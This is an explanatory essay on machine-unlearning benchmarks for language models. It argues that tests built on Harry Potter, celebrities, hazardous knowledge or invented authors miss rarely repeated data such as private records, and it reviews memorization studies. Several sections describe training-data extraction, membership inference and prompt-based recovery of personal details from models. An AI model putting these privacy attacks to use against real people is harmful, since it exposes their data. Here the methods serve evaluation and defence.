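# Unlearning tests built on famous texts and what they miss about rare data

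## What machine unlearning is and what makes data rare

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. Work on removing single examples from simple classifiers goes back more than two decades. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the wider interest to about 2016, when engineers and policymakers took up unlearning as a way to honour the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. Large language models, the text generators behind systems such as ChatGPT, have since brought new demands. Novelists want their books removed, and safety researchers want to remove information that would help someone build a weapon.

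Many of the best-known tests of unlearning use famous material such as the Harry Potter novels, but the data that people most want removed is often obscure. Passing a test of forgetting Harry Potter does not by itself show whether a model can forget a phone number that occurred twice in its training data. To draw that conclusion, someone would have to show that forgetting means the same thing in both cases, and that the method and the test work as well on two occurrences as on many thousands.

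### Models with and without the data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, a long run through a very large body of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). Fine-tuning is a much shorter run of further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. A model can learn facts at either stage, and the standard unlearning tests differ in which stage their facts come from. *ICCU* (2026) contrasts TOFU, whose invented facts researchers have to fine-tune into a model before anyone can remove them, with WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge that models largely have from pretraining.

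Machine unlearning divides the training data into two sets. The forget set is the data whose content the model should lose, and the retain set is the data on which it should perform as well as before. The retrained reference model is a new model trained in the same way but without the forget set. An unlearned model is the original model after some method has altered it, and it is judged by how closely it matches the reference.

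It is hard to define when an unlearned model matches a retrained one, because training involves chance. Changing only the order of the examples can change the result, so two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines unlearning as exact when the procedure produces every possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Giving the same answers to a finite list of prompts is not enough. Retraining from scratch trivially meets this definition, but hardly anyone will pay to do it for a large model. A less expensive variant splits the training data into parts and saves intermediate versions of the model, so that a deletion requires repeating only some of the training. However, it has to be in place before training starts, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj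 and colleagues, 2026) describes its overhead as prohibitive at the scale of language models.

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and changes its parameters. Under Shankar and colleagues' formal definition, the probability that unlearning produces a model in any given set is at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus a small allowance δ. When ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning. Such a guarantee needs a proof, but *SoK* (2026) notes that most techniques for large models don't have one; their developers rely on test scores instead. *TRACE* (2026), an attack that tries to reconstruct removed text, recovered far more from an approximately unlearned model than from a retrained one.

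Bogen and colleagues doubt that most of these methods should be called unlearning. They use "removal" only for retraining and for procedures that are provably similar to it. They describe the popular methods as suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely without guaranteeing anything about what remains in the parameters.

The retrained reference model is a less reliable standard than it looks, for different reasons with famous and obscure data. With Harry Potter, it is hard to decide what belongs in the forget set. If only the seven novels are deleted, the reviews, quotations and fan fiction remain, so a model retrained without the novels could still identify Hermione. Two web pages with a phone number on them are much easier to delete, provided that someone can find them. Yet a model retrained without the pages may still produce the number, as Bogen and colleagues point out, because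 it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Some requests name no training text. Xu and colleagues observe that a capability can derive from records that nobody can list, in which case there is no definite set of data to leave out when retraining.

### Four methods and their losses

Four approximate methods recur in the experiments. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss for each, which is the quantity that training tries to minimize. In the table below, F is the forget set and R is the retain set; p is the probability that the current model gives to the recorded answer, and p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The hidden states h and h₀ are the lists of numbers that an inner layer of the current and the original model, respectively, computes from a piece of text. The vector u is chosen at random and then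 held fixed, and the experimenter chooses the settings λ, β and c.

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | mean over F of log p |
| Gradient difference | mean over F of log p − λ · mean over R of log p |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | (2/β) · mean over F of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | mean over F of ‖h − c·u‖² + λ · mean over R of ‖h − h₀‖² |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of every answer in the forget set. Because log p can fall without limit, the loss has no minimum at which training would stop. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a simple classifier, the training steps do not shrink even after the answer has become improbable. The model therefore keeps moving away from its original state at a steady rate, and in the paper's experiments, language models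 ended up producing gibberish.

Gradient difference adds a term that rewards good predictions on the retain set, which helps preserve other knowledge. The model's output on the forget set can still become incoherent. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model trained this way for the name of an invented author, it repeated the fragment "narr" over and over.

NPO lowers the probability of each recorded answer relative to the original model, and its updates weaken as that probability falls. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by the weight 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β), where p is the answer's current probability and p₀ is its probability under the original model. The weight starts at 1, when p equals p₀. With β set to 1, it falls to about 0.02 by the time p has dropped to a hundredth of p₀, so further training has little effect on that answer. Asked about the same author, a model that Zhang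 and colleagues had treated with NPO and a retain term replied in a fluent sentence with the wrong name. However, probabilities must sum to one, so lowering the probability of the recorded answer raises the probability of other outputs. Shankar and colleagues warn that some of these are paraphrases of the information the model was supposed to lose.

RMU trains on a model's hidden states instead of its answers, pushing those for forget-set text towards a random vector and keeping those for retain-set text close to their original values. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) report in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, so its replies on the targeted subject come out wrong or nonsensical. They also found that the method is less effective in middle and later layers, where hidden states can be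 too large for the chosen value of c, the factor that scales the random vector.

None of these losses includes a term for how often an item occurred in training. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) object in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* that existing methods treat the fact that Montreal is a city in Canada the same way as the first author's phone number. They and Borisiuk and colleagues both report that frequent facts are harder to erase, so equal treatment in the formula need not produce equal results.

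### Three senses of "rare"

Researchers may call data rare because a string has few copies, a fact has few mentions, or an item differs greatly from the rest of the training data.

The number of copies is the simplest measure of rarity to define. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that duplication in web text follows a power law, in which a small share of the data recurs many times and the number of copies then drops steeply. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech has many copies, while most of what private people write has very few. The cutoff for rarity is a convention. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, class a passage as highly duplicated if it has at least six copies. Exact counts also miss near-copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, found that almost 30 per cent of the duplicated sequences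 in the Pile, a public training dataset, had at least one further version that differed by no more than four tokens.

A fact can be worded in many ways, so counting its mentions takes a different procedure. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counts the documents that contain both the subject of a question and its answer. Krishnan and colleagues count how often the two occur within 200 tokens of each other. Borisiuk and colleagues use the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, a measure of popularity, as a proxy for frequency instead of counting mentions in the training data. The obscure end of their question set includes the atomic number of hassium and the discoverer of a pulsar, but page views can't measure the rarity of a private person's phone number, which has no Wikipedia page.

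The number of copies of a sentence can easily differ from the number of times its fact is mentioned. A blogger's roundabout sentence mentioning that Paris is the capital of France may exist in a single copy, while the fact appears thousands of times elsewhere. Deleting that sentence from the training data would not change the model's knowledge of Paris.

An example can also be rare in another sense, by being unlike the rest of the data. One measure of this is a score that Feldman and Zhang proposed for classifiers in 2020. It is the probability that a model trained with the example gets it right, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. The model trained without the example is the retrained reference model, so the score measures how much unlearning has to undo. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the score to grade how hard an example is to unlearn. Examples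 with high scores tend to be atypical ones that a model would not have learned from the rest of the data.

An item can be atypical and still have many copies. Copyright traps, for example, are artificial passages that an author plants in published text to detect later whether a developer trained on it. Shilov and colleagues describe earlier designs that repeat one such passage up to 1,000 times. A predictable item can also lack copies. Prashanth and colleagues give the example of a sequence that pairs rising line numbers with rising hexadecimal codes. The training data might contain no copy of it, but a model could still continue it perfectly because the pattern allows only one continuation.

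Confusing the different senses of "rare" leads to contradictory advice. *Scrub It Out!* (2025), a study of models that write code, suggests that samples with few duplicates may be outliers that the model has learned only weakly, so removing them does less damage. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* argues that atypical examples are harder to unlearn and that removing them may reduce performance on the retain set more. Both may be right about their own data, since the first sorts examples by number of copies and the second by similarity to other examples. The lowest band in *Scrub It Out!* starts at five copies, so it excludes the phone number that occurs twice. That number is also hard to classify by similarity, because its format is common but its digits are arbitrary.

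### What each reason for removal counts as success

People want data removed from models mainly for copyright, privacy or safety reasons, and a result that is good enough for one can fall short for the others.

The usual standard for copyright is that the model no longer outputs the text verbatim. This simplifies the law. In the United States, an output can infringe if its expression is "substantially similar" to the original's, though anyone may use the original's facts and ideas. The standard still concerns outputs, and Shankar and colleagues accept that suppression is enough to meet it under ordinary conditions. A Harry Potter test that checks only what the model writes applies this kind of standard.

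Protecting privacy requires removing every trace of a person from the model, not just preventing it from reciting their data. A model that never recites someone's medical record can still reveal that the record was in its training data. Membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data, exploits the tendency of models to give text from their training a higher probability than comparable text from elsewhere. Shankar and colleagues, who rank defences by depth, set the minimum for personal data at weakening the model's internal representation of it. That seems lenient, since weakening a trace does not remove it. On the other hand, Bogen and colleagues point out that a deletion request may have nothing to do with outputs. A person who never consented to the use of a record may be content once the record has no part in training, even if the model can still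 predict its contents from data about similar people.

When the goal of unlearning is safety, it succeeds if the model has no dangerous capability left that a user could use. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain that unlearning is more attractive than training a model to refuse because jailbreak prompts can get around refusals but can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. Shankar and colleagues apply the strictest standard, equivalence to a model that never had the data, and conclude that no method they reviewed reliably meets it. Safety is also the goal for which the forget set is hardest to define. Bogen and colleagues note that formulas for toxic molecules follow from an ordinary high school chemistry curriculum, and few people would want a model that had lost all that chemistry.

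## What the standard tests ask a model to forget

The standard unlearning tests include one group of questions about the forget set, which the unlearned model should answer badly, and another about what it should still know. Some tests use material the model learned in pretraining. In others, researchers first fine-tune the model on the material, so they know exactly what there is to remove.

### Pretrained novels, celebrities and hazards

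The Harry Potter novels became a test case when Eldan and Russinovich tried to remove them from Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023). They had no access to Meta's training data, so they could not count the copies of the novels in it. But the model had clearly learned the story. When completing a sentence about Harry's two best friends, it put nearly all its probability on "Ron" or "Hermione".

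Their method trains the model towards the words that a reader who had never heard of Harry Potter might expect. GPT-4, a larger model from OpenAI, listed about 1,500 names and phrases specific to the books and gave each a neutral substitute, such as "Skyball" for Quidditch. The original model then processed the text with these substitutes and gave every possible next token a score, v. A copy of the model with extra training on the novels processed the unaltered text and gave its own scores, v⁺. The target score for each token was v − 5 · max(0, v⁺ − v), which lowers the score of any token that the extra training had made more likely. Eldan and Russinovich then fine-tuned the original model on the unaltered text, treating the token with the highest target score as the right answer at each position. This took about one hour on a graphics processor, compared with 184,000 hours for pretraining.

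To measure the result, they had GPT-4 write 300 prompts from random passages of the novels, then graded the completions. A detail unique to the books counted five times as much as one that was only typical of them, such as a wizard the prompt hadn't suggested. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while results on general benchmarks dropped by less than three percentage points.

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) covers 200 famous people, the ones in a public ranking whose Wikipedia pages had the most views. GPT-4 wrote questions from those pages, and the researchers discarded every question that Llama 3 8B, a later Meta model, could not already answer. They give developers only each person's name, with no forget set of documents, because facts about someone like Stephen King come from more pages than anyone could find. Developers can, for example, have the original model write about the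 person and then apply an unlearning method to that text.

RWKU checks forgetting with 13,131 prompts. About half are adversarial, designed to trick the model into giving the answer, for instance through role play. The rest are direct questions and sentences with a blank to fill in. Another 11,379 prompts cover "neighbours", the people and things linked from the target's Wikipedia page, which the model should still be able to answer questions about. In the 2024 experiments, unlearned models revealed more of the information they were meant to forget in response to blanks and adversarial prompts than to direct questions.

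WMDP tests whether a model has forgotten hazardous knowledge rather than facts about people. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and computer security. The paper reports 4,157 questions, and the public release has 3,668. Because publishing dangerous facts would defeat the purpose, the questions cover knowledge that leads up to such facts, is close to them or forms part of them. Unlearning succeeds on this test if accuracy falls towards 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, while the score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, holds steady, though a low WMDP score may not mean the model is harmless.

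Li and colleagues sort knowledge by how hazardous it is, not by how often it occurs in training data, which probably varies a good deal. Li and colleagues describe part of the biology as information that a low-skilled person can find through routine online searches. That suggests many mentions, but a laboratory technique from a specialist paper may have very few.

### Texts added by fine-tuning

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) doubt that celebrities are the right target for unlearning. They ask what it would mean for a model to forget a former president of the United States, and they expect people to use the right to be forgotten only for documents that are rare in the pretraining data. Their example is a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article.

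To imitate that case under controlled conditions, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. In a first trial with 50 authors, GPT-4 put most of the births in the 1970s and filled the book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers", so they set attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance. They then fine-tuned models for five epochs, or complete passes through the full set. ROUGE, a measure of how much of the correct answer's wording appears in a reply, rose from 0.36 to 0.98 for Llama-2-7B.

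The model must forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors. A statistical test compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference model on the forget set. Questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the world in general test whether the model has kept its other knowledge. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove ten authors from Llama-2-7B, performance fell most on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general knowledge.

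TOFU uses invented authors who don't appear in the pretraining data at all, so they are neither famous nor rare there. The model trains on 20 question-answer pairs about each author five times, for a total of 100 short texts, in a brief run at the end of its training. But the private person in the single Wikipedia article may appear only once among trillions of tokens. TOFU's standard version also repeats the material about every invented author equally often, so it cannot show whether frequency matters.

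*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also uses the Harry Potter novels, but with a base model deliberately chosen because its pretraining data did not include them. The model is then fine-tuned on the books for five epochs, so the test covers a famous story whose actual text the model has seen about five times. A second version of the test does the same with BBC news articles that appeared after the base model's release.

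Lee and colleagues judge an unlearned model by six criteria. The model should not reproduce the text, answer questions about it or reveal that it was part of the training data. It should keep its other knowledge, and unlearning should still work when the forget set is large or when deletion requests come one after another. In the Harry Potter version, the retain set is a fan encyclopedia of the series. Gradient ascent and NPO both reduced reproduction of the novels to zero, but their scores on the fan encyclopedia also fell to zero, so the models had lost knowledge they were supposed to keep.

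*LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of the six tests with material that looks like a private record. It combines 393 very short stories written by a language model, 405 invented biographies and 589 real biographies from Wikipedia. Each invented person has a phone number, an email address, a home address and a US Social Security number from a range that cannot belong to anyone. The researchers fine-tuned two models until they could complete every document perfectly. They divide the documents about equally between a forget set and a retain set, then test whether the model can finish a document from its opening and answer questions about it, and whether membership inference still detects it. In their trials, gradient ascent erased the models' knowledge of the retain set along with the forget set.

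### A gap at the rare end

The table below arranges the tests by how often the content occurs in pretraining and by whether researchers also fine-tuned the model on it.

| Frequency in pretraining | No added fine-tuning | With added fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Very frequent | Who's Harry Potter?; RWKU | MUSE books (famous story, but new text) |
| Uncounted, probably mixed | WMDP | LUME's real biographies |
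| Rare | *empty* | *empty* |
| Absent | *not possible* | TOFU; MUSE news; LUME's stories and invented biographies |

The phone number that appears on two web pages belongs in the third row, which has no standard test. The studies by Krishnan et al. and Borisiuk et al. come closer because they compare pretrained facts of different frequency, but neither is an established test.

One reason for the gap is that test designers need content the model demonstrably knows. RWKU's filter keeps only questions that Llama 3 answers correctly, which ensures there is something to forget but also removes most of what a model learned weakly. A similar choice shaped TDEC, a collection of 20,000 passages from the Pile that developers use to test whether a model still recites text. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe these passages as easy to extract.

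LUME's real biographies could have helped fill the gap. Ramakrishna and colleagues used OLMo models, whose training data is public, so a researcher could count how often each of the 589 people appears in it. But the fine-tuning then trained the models to recite all 589 biographies perfectly. After that, it would be hard to see any difference between a person mentioned three times in pretraining and one mentioned three thousand times.

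In the right-hand column, test designers control the number of repetitions and could easily vary it, for example by adding some records once and others fifty times. TOFU and MUSE instead use five passes for everything. Even a record added once would differ from a rare pretrained one, because it would come at the end of training, with little later text to weaken the memory.

### Why famous texts are convenient

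A famous text is a good place to start. A model's failure to produce a text is evidence of unlearning only if the model had learned it in the first place, and there is no doubt that it had learned Harry Potter. Questions are also easy to write, and GPT-4 could supply both the prompts and the list of names to replace because it had learned the books too. Failures are also easy to spot. Almost any reader will notice when an unlearned model mentions Hogwarts, but only someone with access to the original record can tell whether a ten-digit phone number is correct.

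Publishing a test built on a famous text harms nobody. Eldan and Russinovich could release their model and invite the public to look for remnants of the text, which no one could responsibly do with a model that might still contain a real patient's file. To publish their own tests safely, Li and colleagues had to remove sensitive and export-controlled information from their questions, and Ramakrishna and colleagues had to invent their personal data.

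Some of these advantages also make the test less representative. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that the novels' unusual names may have helped their method, and that textbooks and other non-fiction contain few such words. But they also say the books' heavy presence in training data makes the task harder, because the slightest hint in a prompt can bring back related details. A private record differs from the novels in both respects, so it could be easier or harder to remove. In early experiments, GPT-4 could still pick out the distinctive names in a text it did not know, which suggests that at least this step might work on obscure material.

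### Knowledge from outside the forget set

Eldan and Russinovich found some leaks themselves. Their model included Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools and supplied "Mudblood" as the insult for wizards with non-magical parents. They describe this as Wikipedia-level knowledge, which people can acquire without reading the novels. Their forget set contained the novels and a million tokens of artificial blog posts and encyclopedia entries about them, but left out subjects such as the merchandise and the theme park. They suspect the leaks came from text about those subjects.

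*The Boy Who Survived* (2024) describes a small experiment in which the released model still repeatedly brought up Harry Potter. In one reply, it said that "muggle" comes from the Harry Potter books, which it attributed to Terry Pratchett. The unlearning had damaged the model's knowledge of who wrote the series but not the link between the word and the books. The format of the question also matters. The model had learned to avoid the story when continuing a sentence, but Thaker and colleagues note that Lynch and colleagues got accurate answers from it with multiple-choice questions.

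Ramakrishna and colleagues object to MUSE because of such outside sources, naming Wikipedia and social media, and made their own stories artificial for that reason. These sources make raw scores hard to interpret, but Lee and colleagues partly addressed the problem by fine-tuning a retrained reference model on the fan encyclopedia alone. This model scored 28.9 out of 100 on questions about the novels, while the model also trained on the books scored 59.4. An unlearned model should therefore score near 28.9, not zero.

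Not all of the 28.9 reflects knowledge of Harry Potter from other sources, because the score gives partial credit for shared words. In the news version, the reference model scored 33.1 on articles it had never seen. The comparison is still useful. Lee and colleagues tried a simplified form of Eldan and Russinovich's method, which subtracts the effect of extra training on the novels each time the model picks a token. The resulting model could no longer recite the books (its score fell from 99.8 to 18.0), but it still knew what happened in them (its score for answering questions fell only from 59.4 to 55.7). The fan encyclopedia cannot explain most of that knowledge, because the reference model had trained on it too.

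In this respect, a famous text makes unlearning look harder than it would be for a private record with few other sources.

### Questions that involve both sets

In most of the tests, each prompt asks about either something the model should have forgotten or something it should have kept, but not both. Thaker and colleagues asked TOFU models about one author of each kind in a single prompt. A retrained reference model got the forgotten author wrong and the other one right, as it should. A model trained to answer questions about the forgotten authors with "I don't know" refused the whole prompt. ECO, which uses a separate classifier to recognise questions about the forget set, answered both questions in one example and refused both in many others. Both methods had looked good when the questions were asked separately. Gradient ascent was more stable, though its answers were worse to begin with.

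For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues made a smaller change, replacing one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material for unlearning. The right answer was unchanged, so this should not have mattered. Over all subjects, accuracy fell by 12 per cent for the original model and 27 per cent for a model treated with RMU. In college biology, the figures were 2 and 20 per cent. The original model's losses show that some of the damage comes from the general fragility of multiple-choice tests, but unlearning made the damage much worse.

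Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) turned both ideas into a benchmark, BLUR. They joined questions about Harry Potter to questions about other fiction, such as *His Dark Materials*, and measured how much of the original model's answer to the second question remained after unlearning. The table gives their results for gradient ascent on three of the tests. A score of 1 would mean that the whole answer remained.

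| Test | Second question alone | Both questions together |
|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter? | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| RWKU | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| WMDP | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The scores fall by a factor of two to four, but Hu and colleagues do not report the same score for the original model when it gets both questions at once. That model's answer to the second question might also change or get shorter when it answers both in one reply, so unlearning may account for only part of the drop. Their version of the multiple-choice experiment shows a clear difference between methods. When a term from the forget set was among the wrong options, RMU's accuracy on MMLU fell from 61 to 50 per cent, while gradient ascent and NPO stayed within two points of their earlier scores. RMU works by disrupting hidden states, and a single term may be enough to trigger that disruption.

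Shortcuts also score well when the data is separated this neatly. Thaker and colleagues "solved" TOFU without changing the model. They searched each question and answer for the full name of a forgotten author and replaced the reply with a refusal wherever they found one. This blocked every question about the forgotten authors in the two smaller tasks and 99.7 per cent in the largest, without blocking anything else. The filter works because the names are invented and nobody in the retain set shares them. A private person often shares a name with hundreds of others, so the same filter would block questions about all of them.

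ECO succeeded on WMDP because its classifier relied on the word "college". The testing software put a line naming the subject above each question, and many of the harmless subjects had "college" in their names, while the hazardous ones did not. Without that line, the classifier's accuracy was 37 per cent, worse than guessing between the two groups.

Keeping the test material secret makes this kind of shortcut harder. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on the LUME data in which teams submitted their unlearning code instead of a finished model. The organisers ran the code under a time limit on documents the teams had never seen, so the teams could not tune a filter to particular names or simply retrain on the documents to be kept. The two groups of questions were still separate, though, because each question concerned a single document from one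 set or the other.

### Tests in use in 2026

Thaker and colleagues examined 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82 per cent used separate forget and retain questions, and 31 per cent used TOFU or WMDP. Later papers still refer to these and similar tests. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (December 2025) called TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (February 2026) relies on both versions of MUSE, which use the Harry Potter novels and BBC articles. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (July 2026) cites TOFU, RWKU, WMDP and LUME, and the September survey by Xu and colleagues still cites *Who's Harry Potter?*, though a citation does not prove that anyone ran the test.

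*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (June 2026) also uses Harry Potter as its test case. It proposes a model whose developers can switch off what it learned from a particular source. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and the seven novels, and a second model of the same size on web text alone. The second model serves as the retrained reference that Eldan and Russinovich lacked.

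## How the number of copies affects what a model memorizes

Studies of memorization, unlike the standard unlearning tests, vary how often a text occurs in training. They measure what a model has stored before any unlearning. If a model retains almost nothing of a phone number that occurred twice in training, an unlearning method has little to remove, and its success is hard to demonstrate.

### Counting copies in the Pile

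Carlini, Lee and colleagues published the best-known measurement in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). They studied GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, because its training data, the Pile, is public. A random sample of the Pile would have contained hardly any heavily repeated text, so they first grouped sequences by number of copies, from 2 to about 900. One group held sequences with 6 to 8 copies, for example, and another held those with 724 to 861. From each group, they drew 1,000 sequences at each of ten lengths, from 50 to 500 tokens.

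For each sequence, they gave the model everything except the last 50 tokens and had it continue by choosing the most probable token at each step. A sequence counted as extractable only if the model reproduced all 50 missing tokens, about 25 words, exactly. The extractable share rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 5 copies to 50 added about as many percentage points as going from 50 to 500. With 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter model reproduced 53.6 per cent of the sequences that had 100 copies. A small share of the sequences with only a few copies was also extractable.

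A model can complete some sequences correctly without having memorized them. GPT-2 XL, an older model with different training data, completed about 6 per cent of the same sequences, against 40 per cent for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of GPT-2's successes were number series, repetitions and common phrases. The sequences with few copies that the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced also tended to be easy to complete. The low rate for rare sequences may therefore overstate the risk that a model will reproduce a phone number, whose digits nobody can guess from a pattern.

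Even a low rate of memorization matters because so much text is rare. Suppose a model could recite one in every thousand private records in its training set. If the set held a million of these records, the model would expose a thousand people, but a researcher who tested a hundred of the records would probably find nothing to unlearn.

The result also depends on the prompt. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33 per cent of the test sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65 per cent after 450. Most users do not have the opening of a training document, so Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared such prompts with more ordinary ones on three models whose full training data is searchable. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 were at least 50 tokens long and appeared in full in a training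 document. With the real opening of a training document, 14 to 52 did. With no prompt, or a single common word, the models reproduced about as much training text as with real openings, or more, in three of four comparisons. Most of that text was duplicated licences, code and templates, so unprompted output mainly reveals text that appears often in the training data.

The number of copies does not alone determine what a model memorizes. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with T5, a family of models that learn by filling in blanks, and found much less memorization and no steady rise with the number of copies. Sequences with 138 to 158 copies were easier for T5 to memorize than those with 159 to 196, apparently because many in the first group were mostly blank space. Removing duplicates before training reduced the share memorized from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent among sequences with fewer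 than 35 copies in the original data. It made no difference for sequences with more than about 100 copies, perhaps because the cleaning had missed slightly altered versions. According to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates from prompts, Shilov and colleagues estimated that such versions contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact copies.

GPT-Neo is small by current standards. Carlini and colleagues expected that much larger models would memorize many sequences repeated only a handful of times.

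### Copies inserted at random

Widely copied texts often differ in content from rarely copied ones. A software licence is more formulaic than a diary entry, so comparing the two mixes the effect of copying with the effect of content. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this by randomly choosing how many copies of each text to include in a model's training data.

The researchers trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each of the four combinations, they trained a standard model on the web text alone and a "perturbed" model on the same text with extra passages inserted. The standard model serves as a retrained reference model for everything they inserted. The insertions included passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chats and exam questions. They inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times,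 though some smaller collections used fewer of these counts. To keep the counts accurate, they removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the insertions. Together, the copies made up only 0.08 per cent of the smaller training set and 0.016 per cent of the larger one.

On nearly every task, the models trained on 500 billion tokens needed more copies to reach the same level of memorization than those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. A biography with 16 copies occurs 1.6 times per 10 billion tokens in the smaller training set and 0.32 times in the larger one, where it would need 80 copies to be as frequent. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and 16 copies in that much data amount to roughly 0.01 per 10 billion. The number of times a record occurs is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the training data.

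Dilution does not make rare text safe in a large model, because memorization increases with model size. At the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the smaller one, and its memorization became measurable with fewer copies. Commercial models have both more parameters and more training data than Hubble's, and the experiment can't show whether size or dilution has the stronger effect at that scale.

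When the copies appear in training also matters. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models, each with all the insertions placed in a single half or quarter of the run. By the end of training, the model with insertions in the first quarter showed no memorization of them, while the model with insertions in the last quarter had memorized more than one with insertions spread throughout. Measurements during training explain these results, since memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while copies were still appearing, peaked after the last one, and then declined.

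Because of this decline, text fine-tuned into a model, as in TOFU, MUSE and LUME, is a poor guide to pretraining text with the same number of copies. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, 2026) studied both duplicated and rare sequences in Pythia, another open family of models, and found that the lower layers are the most involved in memorizing and forgetting. They could also suppress memorized text in the finished model by altering a small set of influential parameters.

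Whether a text with few copies counts as memorized depends on the measure. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to raise its probability detectably, but exact recitation became more common only at 16. After four copies, models began to favour the wording they were trained on over another wording of the same sentence. A single copy improved answers on three sets of exam questions. These results are averages over many texts, but for an individual text with one copy, membership inference on the same models did little better than chance.

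A model can thus fail to recite a rare text both before and after unlearning, even though the text has changed the model's probabilities. A recitation test would then not show whether the unlearning method worked.

### Recovering personal details

Hubble's invented biographies show that an attacker's success depends heavily on what they already know. Each biography follows a template that gives a person's nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and a long random identifier. Wei and colleagues hid one detail and asked the model to choose it from 10 candidates, or 15 for email addresses. In a harder version, the model had to write the detail itself.

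When the attacker knew most of the rest of the record, accuracy on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was close to 100 per cent after only 16 copies. Accuracy was far lower when the attacker knew only the name. The researchers call the name-only attack "strong" because it assumes less prior knowledge, not because it works better.

The kind of detail matters too. Email addresses were easy to recover in every version of the attack, perhaps partly because an address often resembles its owner's name. The random identifier was recoverable when the model had the preceding biography but not from the name alone, which the model tended to follow with a generic statement instead. A failed question therefore did not mean that the model had not stored the answer. Some correct answers also needed no memorization, since even the standard models, which had never seen the biographies,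 could often infer a nationality from a name.

Results also depend on the direction of the question. The researchers inserted chats under invented usernames and then tested whether the model could match each username with a description of its owner. The descriptions were not in the training data. The model did little better than chance when it had to choose the right description for a username. When it had to choose the right username for a description, the best accuracy on chats with 64 copies was 34 per cent, against 10 per cent for guessing.

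Asking "What is this person's number?" would be a weak test for a phone number that appears on two web pages, because someone with the rest of the page could supply the surrounding text and the model might then complete the number. Hubble does not establish that two copies would be enough for a model to memorize it, particularly in a much larger training set.

### Fame and paraphrase

Wei and colleagues expected a model to learn text from a famous book more easily than text from an obscure one, even from the same number of copies, because many people discuss famous books. They took 1,000-character passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free electronic books. Some came from books with more than 5,000 downloads and others from books with fewer than 100, and they inserted both kinds equally often.

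The 1-billion-parameter models memorized passages from popular and less popular books about equally well. The 8-billion-parameter models gave passages from popular books a slightly higher probability and reproduced them slightly more often. A famous book's advantage in ordinary training data therefore seems to come mostly from having more copies and quotations, not from the discussion around it. The comparison is limited because download counts are a rough measure of fame, few old books are as widely discussed as Harry Potter, and the tests measured recall of wording, not of plot. Still, the results are a reason to treat popularity as a stand-in for frequency rather than a separate cause of memorization.

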